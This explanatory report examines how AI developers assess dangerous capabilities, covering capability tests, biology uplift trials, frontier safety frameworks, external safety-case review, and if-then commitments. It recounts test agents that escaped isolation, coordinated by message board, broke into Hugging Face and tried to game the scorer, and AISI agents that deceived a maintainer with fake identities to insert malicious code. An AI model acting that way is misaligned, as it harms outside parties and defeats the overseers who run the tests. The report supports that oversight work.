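These results are a good reason not to treat a high score on a written test as proof that a model can turn a novice into a capable attacker. They are weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question.

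The results also do not settle the matter for later models. The strongest models available when the trial began were of the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's last few weeks. Developers have since built specialized biology systems that make fewer errors in analyzing sequences, one of the main weaknesses seen in the trial.

Users may also get better at using AI. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. However, people who used AI more didn't do better at cell culture, so more use alone might not be enough. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

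The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. It provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project, so someone who succeeded in the trial might still fail outside it.

A larger effect in a future trial wouldn't increase the danger by the same factor, because an attack depends on more than laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

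### How do developers deal with false alarms?

Developers can write harder tests, as Google did for cyberattacks, but models may soon pass those too. A company can also revise a threshold that proves too low, as Google did for biology in 2025, but outsiders then need to know what evidence justified the change.

Laboratory trials measure more directly how much a model helps people in practice, but they are slow. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. The co-author writing for METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check what scores on the quicker written tests mean. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of developing a leading biology test. The greater obstacle is finding people who can run such a trial, since this one took a team of four more than a year.

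The co-author acknowledges that the proposal has a limit. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can strengthen the safeguards if people use the model through the company's servers, but not if they have already downloaded its weights. The next trial also has to come soon enough, and misuse has to be unlikely enough, for the extra risk to be tolerable.

Developers can add safeguards whenever they can't rule out a danger. These protect the public if the danger is real, but if it isn't, they may block harmless requests for no benefit. In August 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false positives. Anthropic continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help both researchers and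 attackers.

A company that builds safeguards early has more time to find out which harmless questions they block, so it can block fewer of them. It also already has safeguards to improve when a trial shows that the danger is real.

### Ability and behavior

Even a perfectly accurate capability test may not predict what a model will do. Burden argues that a central purpose of evaluation is to predict how a system will perform once it is in use. Evaluators hope to rule out behavior such as harmful side effects and a tendency to seek power. A score for hacking skill doesn't predict either, so a developer that focuses on dangerous abilities may become too confident that the model is safe in other ways.

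Capability tests are a good place to begin because a model's tendencies matter less if it can't cause severe harm. Ability is also easier to test, since a model either solves a challenge or doesn't. This argument becomes less persuasive as models gain dangerous abilities, because the outcome then depends more on how models use those abilities.

Two incidents in July 2026 showed that the difference matters even during a test.

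### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To estimate the models' maximum hacking ability, the company turned off the filters that stop its public models from doing high-risk cyber work (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access and could reach outside software only through a shared internal service for downloading packages.

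The agents used that service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and later into more of OpenAI's systems. Signs of trouble had been appearing for weeks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
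|---|---|---|
| **May** | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant it was |
| **June 26–27** | Gained administrator access to the shared service | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop |
| **July 4–8** | Overloaded the service, causing an outage | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests |
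| **July 8–12** | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| **July 13–19** | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Redwood Research (2026).

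Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up.

In July, OpenAI said that the models had been looking for solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had found a shortcut that gave them the hidden text without solving the task. But after reading a public description of ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained without using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking Hugging Face.

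The test was meant to measure hacking skill, and the attack revealed a great deal of it. But OpenAI could not have predicted from any score on the 898 tasks that the agents would use that skill on another company. Some agents recognized that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, although most of the agents ran on the same model and so had much the same abilities.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read more than 1,000 long transcripts, and didn't study the earlier events in training or the later break-in at OpenAI. These limits make the exact numbers less certain, but both companies confirmed that the attack happened.

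OpenAI has introduced stricter isolation and monitoring, and it now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. If the most serious kind of alert goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because it improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if people act on it, which they didn't do in June.

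Turning off safeguards makes a capability test more accurate, since it shows what an attacker might get from the model, but it can also make the test more dangerous. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. So the incident is a poor guide to how often a public version would behave this way, but it is strong evidence that developers need to protect outsiders while they test.

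### AISI's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar problem at the UK institute later the same month. AISI gave seven models a simulated network to attack and ran the test 122 times. It turned off the developers' cyber filters and, unlike OpenAI, deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent because some agents found instructions and accounts that an earlier agent had left online.

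In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and it edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents.

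Nobody had told the agents to deceive people or forbidden it. The task was hard, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes made it look impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI is also unsure whether the agents always understood that they were dealing with real people. If they thought the people were part of the simulation, their behavior is weaker evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

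AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff stopped the tests within an hour. The institute is now adding tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In October it reported progress on security but said work remained.

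These changes limit the damage an agent can do but don't make it less likely to try. They may also make tests less realistic, since a real attacker would have open internet access.

The incidents also affected a wider risk assessment. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in August because it was more uncertain after the disclosures about cyber tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The models' hacking scores alone would not have justified that change.

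Cheating makes scores harder to interpret. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that finds the answer online may score higher than its hacking skill warrants, so testers have to check both whether and how it succeeded.

Developers can also test behavior directly, but the results may not apply to other situations. For example, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in the tests that OpenAI built after the July incident. But on September 28, AISI reported that Astra attempted unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulations of a different kind of attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. Both results can be correct, but a developer that ran only the first tests would have missed the problem AISI found.

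## When does a holistic assessment reach the wrong conclusion?

A holistic assessment is an argument, so it can be wrong even if every test behind it is accurate. The assessors may overlook a harm or treat a guess as a measurement. They usually work for the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders may be unable to check their reasoning.

### Harms that nobody listed

Suppose a developer studies five ways its model could cause a disaster and estimates a 0.1% yearly chance for each, or about 0.5% in total. If a sixth way, which nobody thought of, has a 2% yearly chance, the real risk is about 2.5%, five times the estimate, and more work on the first five can't correct the error.

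In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. They concentrated on fixed categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and didn't describe how staff would notice a danger outside them.

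Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion would score 51% overall, though this varied by area.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk governance** | 20% | 75% |
| **Risk treatment** | 21% | 54% |
| **Risk identification** | 16% | 47% |
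| **Risk analysis and evaluation** | 17% | 28% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but this would help much less with risk analysis, where even the best practices add up to only 28%. This may be because other industries worked out committees and audits long ago, while methods for analyzing AI risk are still developing.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company may search for unfamiliar dangers without promising to, or promise to and not do it. The researchers also recorded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published new frameworks since then.

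A developer can't list every harm in advance, but it can ask testers to look for unexpected ones without giving them a list, and it can allow for undiscovered harms in its risk estimate.

### Judgment presented as measurement

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, which is the most risk they will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Readers can easily spot this vagueness, but they are less likely to recognize a judgment when it comes with a number.

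Among other criticisms of Anthropic's February Risk Report, for example, METR (2026) thought a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. Too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

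A small survey can seem more decisive than it is. In a hypothetical survey where ten randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't replace a researcher, as many as 26% of all staff might still think it can, because a sample of ten would miss all of them about 5% of the time. With nine answers, the figure is 28%, so miscounting one answer matters much less than having such a small sample.

METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had argued about full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

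In August, the disputed judgment was whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic judged in its public Risk Report that it hadn't. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2x, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of Anthropic's indicators.

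Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. Anthropic may therefore have judged the overall risk correctly but been wrong about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

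METR's own estimate for October also depended on judgment. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

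In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. That same week, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Assessors have to use judgment when the question is this hard to measure, but they can show where they used it. METR did this by publishing its range and acknowledging that its team wasn't unanimous.

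### Can a developer judge its own model?

Commercial pressure can affect an assessment even if nobody lies, because people who expect a model to pass may look less hard for reasons it should fail.

Companies could protect themselves with internal checks, but Stelling and colleagues found few in the frameworks. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar position. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so it would be hard to show that they had broken a commitment.

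The law may encourage flexible wording. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. But flexible wording is sensible when nobody knows which safeguards will work, and the developer knows its model better than any outsider.

An assessment can miss a serious danger when the people responsible for it expect a good result. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems wrote a safety case for Britain's fleet of Nimrod military aircraft. On September 2, 2006, one of them, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

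Haddon-Cave found that those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became a paper exercise that left many hazards unresolved. An AI developer may be tempted to assume that a new model is safe because it resembles earlier ones that caused no disaster. Thirty years of flying proved to be weak evidence of safety, and AI developers have only a few years of experience with models that keep changing.

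### A safety case under outside review

Outsiders with nothing to gain from a release may notice what the developer misses. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, using a safety case that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. The six reviewers had backgrounds in safety assurance, AI governance and machine learning, though some were new to safety cases.

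Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, wasn't able to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Their argument had two parts:

- To cause such harm, a model would need to be as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled humans, and would also need at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, according to tests of stealth and situational awareness.

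If both parts are true, the conclusion follows, and Google DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model has good intentions. The reviewers praised this choice. They also found the argument clearly presented and the tests thoughtful, and commended the company for publishing the tests and listing some ways its argument might fail.

But the reviewers couldn't tell exactly what the case covered. Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The company didn't specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal" use meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the case had influenced any decision about releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise.

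The reviewers objected most strongly to the first part of the argument. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Each disaster required only one bad change to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth.

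The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike failure is well above it. Although both were accidents, a hostile model with the same access could make a similar change on purpose, and it wouldn't need to stay hidden once the damage was done. Google DeepMind could reply that people would check a model's work more closely than they checked the CrowdStrike update. It would then have to describe those checks, and the reviewers found that the case didn't describe them adequately.

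The second part of the argument had better support. The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do the kinds of tasks tested, but weak evidence that it lacked these abilities in real use. This was partly because Google DeepMind hadn't shown that the model had performed as well as it could.

The case could also go out of date quickly. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers have a commercial reason to increase it. The reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to state in advance what behavior would make the argument invalid.

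They also recommended that developers of future cases state which decision the case supports, what harm it covers, and how and where people will use the system. If some evidence has to stay secret, trusted reviewers should be able to see it under controlled conditions. Reviewers should work out for themselves how the system could lead to disaster before reading the developer's account, then make the strongest case they can that it is unsafe. Developers and reviewers should both examine how the company works as well as the model, because industries such as aviation never rely on product tests alone.

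The reviewers applied the standard for deciding whether to use a system, which would be too strict if the case was only research. They also had little contact with Google DeepMind, which might have resolved some of their doubts. One reviewer, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, also worked on the framework ratings, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

Holistic assessment can also be too slow. Six people each spent one day a week on the review for three months, which is about the time between the releases of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

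### Arguments that outsiders can't check

A developer can answer many objections by writing more, but a longer argument takes more work to check. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has more than 60 pages on misalignment alone. That section expands the four steps described earlier into eight main claims, several of which depend on further claims.

If a conclusion depends on eight independent claims all being true, and a reader is 95% sure of each, the reader should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion (0.95⁸). Anthropic's argument isn't that fragile, because some of its claims concern safeguards that would help if other claims were wrong. But readers have to work out which claims are essential and which are backups.

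The report also includes a review by Claude. An AI model can find mistakes in a long document faster than a person can, but Claude can't be an independent reviewer of an assessment of Claude models.

Redactions are a harder problem, because careful reading can't make up for missing evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and to list important evidence it couldn't discuss, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

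Anthropic had a legitimate reason for the redactions, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all. He also suggested that Congress ask to see the full version, which would let someone outside the company check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

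### What outside reviewers can see and publish

METR's access to Anthropic has grown, and the terms have changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

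For the assessment of research speed, Anthropic gave METR internal data from August 12 to October 29, including scores for unreleased models, and arranged interviews with staff. Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

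OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. Apollo Research plans to have six people spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

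| Arrangement | What the reviewers can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument** (October 2026) | The internal version of the Risk Report | Anthropic could block or redact the review, but did neither |
| **METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic** (November 2026) | Internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
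| **METR's employee-like access to Anthropic** (since October 2026) | Internal tools, from inside the company's offices | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| **OpenAI's four embedded assessors** (since November 2026) | Information within each assessor's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Reviewers inside the company can examine more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the timeline of the incident supports it.

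OpenAI's program gives assessors less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

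That rule could discourage the people most worth hearing from, such as an engineer who thinks a manager has ignored a warning. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo also has the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers can take them into account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program and the choice of assessors but judged that the program didn't meet Altman's pledge.

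Wider access doesn't make a reviewer independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

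METR has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning and questioned its conclusion about a threshold, which is a partial answer. But the criticism about authority still holds, because Anthropic grants the access voluntarily. Funding could create a similar problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators, although it says they shouldn't depend financially on the companies they assess.

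### What have the reviews changed?

METR's criticism of the February report affected its text, and METR prepared a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. SecureBio's early findings on GPT-6.2 Astra had a more direct effect. They led OpenAI to supply a version of the model that refused the requests in question.

The November assessment mainly changed what the public knew about the pace of progress at Anthropic. NPR reported that the findings led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

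None of these reviewers can stop a release. OpenAI's assessors have also had little time to influence anything. By early December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the program, neither Transluce's six weeks nor Apollo's four months could have ended.

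## What is gained and lost by relying on one more than the other?

A developer that relies mainly on tests gets quick answers to narrow questions and can run the same tests on every model. A holistic assessment covers more of what makes a release dangerous, but it takes longer, costs more and depends more on judgment.

| | Early-warning tests | Holistic assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Days or weeks, except for trials with people | Often months |
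| **Cost** | Low for each new model once the tests exist | High, though later assessments can reuse earlier work |
| **Breadth** | Abilities that someone has written a test for | Also propensities, safeguards, likely attackers and the company itself |
| **Repeatability** | High, if testers use the same tasks and tools | Low, since two careful teams may weigh the same evidence differently |
| **Outside checking** | Easy if the tasks are public, but future models may then learn the answers | Outsiders can criticize the reasoning, but may not see the key evidence |
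| **Room for discretion** | Mostly in choosing the tests and thresholds | At every step, including after the results are in |
| **Cost of a miss** | A dangerous model gets no closer look | A dangerous model gets a detailed, convincing defense |
| **Cost of a false alarm** | An unnecessary assessment or safeguard | An unnecessary delay, or a useful model withheld |

Some tests are also faster than others, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Comparing a new model's benchmark scores with an older model's takes days. Testing for a skill that attackers need but lack, such as laboratory troubleshooting, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating most of an attack, with and without the model's help, may be too expensive to do for every model. A developer can stop at the cheapest test that shows the model is too weak to be dangerous.

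Early-warning evaluations usually examine one model at a time. An attacker could combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at practical details, even if neither would set off an alert alone. A holistic assessment can consider this combination if the assessors think of it.

Developers can limit discretion by writing down their methods and scoring rules before they start, which makes it harder to adjust the rules to suit the result. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it, so a rigid plan could commit them to a bad test. Developers could keep the original plan on record and explain each change they make to it.

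### How much work does a first screen save?

Because tests take few resources, a developer can run them on every model and fully assess only the models the tests flag. How well this works depends on how many of the models are dangerous and how good the tests are.

Suppose a test flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. All the numbers in this example are invented. The table shows the results for two groups of 100 models. The fractions are averages.

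| | 10 of 100 models are dangerous | 60 of 100 models are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models flagged** | 9.5 | 57 |
| **Safe models flagged** | 27 | 12 |
| **All models flagged** | 36.5 | 69 |
| **Share of flagged models that are dangerous** | 26% | 83% |
| **Dangerous models not flagged** | 0.5 | 3 |
| **Safe models not flagged** | 63 | 28 |
| **Share of unflagged models that are dangerous** | 0.8% | 9.7% |

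The test is equally accurate in both groups, but a model it doesn't flag has about a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous in the second group, compared with about 1 in 127 in the first. As a developer's models approach a capability threshold, they become more like the second group.

The screen also saves less work in the second group. If a test takes one week of a team's time and a full assessment takes ten, fully assessing all 100 models takes 1,000 weeks. Testing first cuts this to 465 weeks in the first group, but only to 790 in the second. An alert is more informative in the second group, though, because most of the flagged models there are dangerous.

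The test may also get worse as models improve, for example because they recognize it. If it caught only 80% of the dangerous models in the second group, 12 of the 40 unflagged models (30%) would be dangerous.

Whether a developer should rely on an early-warning evaluation that flags nothing depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a full assessment costs $2 million and would reveal any danger in time to prevent harm. Suppose also that a dangerous model that goes undetected has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, for an expected loss of $100 million. In the first group, skipping the assessment of an unflagged model carries an expected loss of about $0.8 million, so the assessment isn't worth its cost. The expected loss rises to $9.7 million in the second group, so the developer should assess unflagged models there too.

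If the chance of disaster were 10% instead of 1%, it would be worth assessing every model in both groups. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may choose to assess too many models rather than too few, because missing a harmful ability is worse than doing extra testing.

### The argument for limits fixed in advance

So far, a flag has only led to a closer look. Some people want it to trigger a decision the developer has made in advance. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with release or development delayed if the safeguards aren't ready.

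His main example is an attacker with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model would reach the limit if its advice gave this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer could then release the model only in settings where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get that advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

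One advantage of early-warning evaluations is that people can agree on a rule tying safeguards to test results without agreeing on how soon the danger will come. Someone who expects it next year should expect safeguards next year, while someone who expects it never to come should expect to pay for little more than the tests. The developer can also work out when it will need the safeguards and hire people in time. It also chooses the rule before it has a finished model that it wants to sell.

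The argument assumes that a developer can specify a limit before a model reaches it, that a test can detect when a model reaches it, and that the developer will then act. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the effort to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so his later account comes from a supporter who tried to make the idea work. He is also married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in the company.

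### Can a developer specify the limit in advance?

Anthropic defined its ASL-3 safeguards but never fully defined those for ASL-4. Even the ASL-3 security standard demanded much more under some readings than others. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people believed it had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing a model's weights, while others thought it didn't cover such employees. He considers the broader standard unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic would probably have met the narrower one without some of the controls it built.

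A developer can also drop a threshold as its models get close to it. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3 kept only the higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also dropped its promise to make an affirmative case at the lower threshold that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks before the change, it had said that automated research was getting harder to rule out.

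*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines limits that someone might have written in 2020. One is that developers should pause if an AI appears deceptive or pretends to be aligned. Models have since done such things, and the post concludes that companies should pause now. But the limit might have been wrong, because models can behave this way while still too weak to cause severe harm. Even then, a developer that had written the limit down would at least have had to explain why it was changing the limit.

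Researchers can check some limits before any model reaches them. In 2024, Karnofsky described experiments in which a human expert stands in for a future AI, advising novices by text message while they attempt harmless laboratory tasks. If the novices still fail, a model that only matches the expert's advice may be less dangerous than the people who set the limit assumed. If they succeed, researchers can identify which advice mattered and test whether real models can give it.

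### Can a test detect that a model has reached it?

This premise has held up better for cyberattacks than for biology. OpenAI settled in 25 days whether Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, partly because a working attack directly proves the ability.

Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single "risk line" that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious danger but late enough for a warning to persuade governments.

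Whether to act on such uncertainty depends on how burdensome the safeguard is. Running extra filters against a danger that may not exist is tolerable. Stopping development for a year on the same evidence would be a much greater burden for a company, and if the danger didn't appear, people might take the company's next warning less seriously.

### Will the developer act?

Anthropic did act when it reached the ASL-3 stage. Making its models resistant to jailbreaks required work from many departments with other priorities. They had to build filters into the company's products, handle complaints about blocked questions, decide on exemption requests and get partner companies to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this without something very like the RSP, although he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. OpenAI also acted when it paused some of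 its internal work with Astra.

The next step would have been much harder for Anthropic. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within about two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attacks at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much, and Anthropic changed the policy instead.

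The prospect of a pause also affected the assessments. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. This is a serious problem for fixed limits, because the more an alert would hurt the company, the stronger its staff's incentive to conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold.

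Bova and colleagues point out that competition can stop developers from paying for tests that produce a good estimate of the danger, or from acting on one. Anthropic's policy had always allowed for competitive pressure to some extent. According to Williams and Freund, its original escape clause covered only an extreme emergency. The second version also let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protections was about to pass a threshold.

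Critics still felt misled. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change dramatically and had hoped it would work mainly by influencing regulation.

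That hope has only partly come true. Some governments now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that they hadn't come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. In 2024, he had warned that voluntary promises wouldn't stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Anthropic's reversal supports that warning. The company acted on its fixed limit when the safeguards were difficult but achievable, but dropped the limit when the safeguards would have required a long pause.

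### The argument for judgment

A fixed limit reflects only what its writers knew at the time. They may have set it at the wrong level or attached the wrong safeguard. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights led it to neglect less glamorous security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack. People who find a rule unreasonable may also try to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose.

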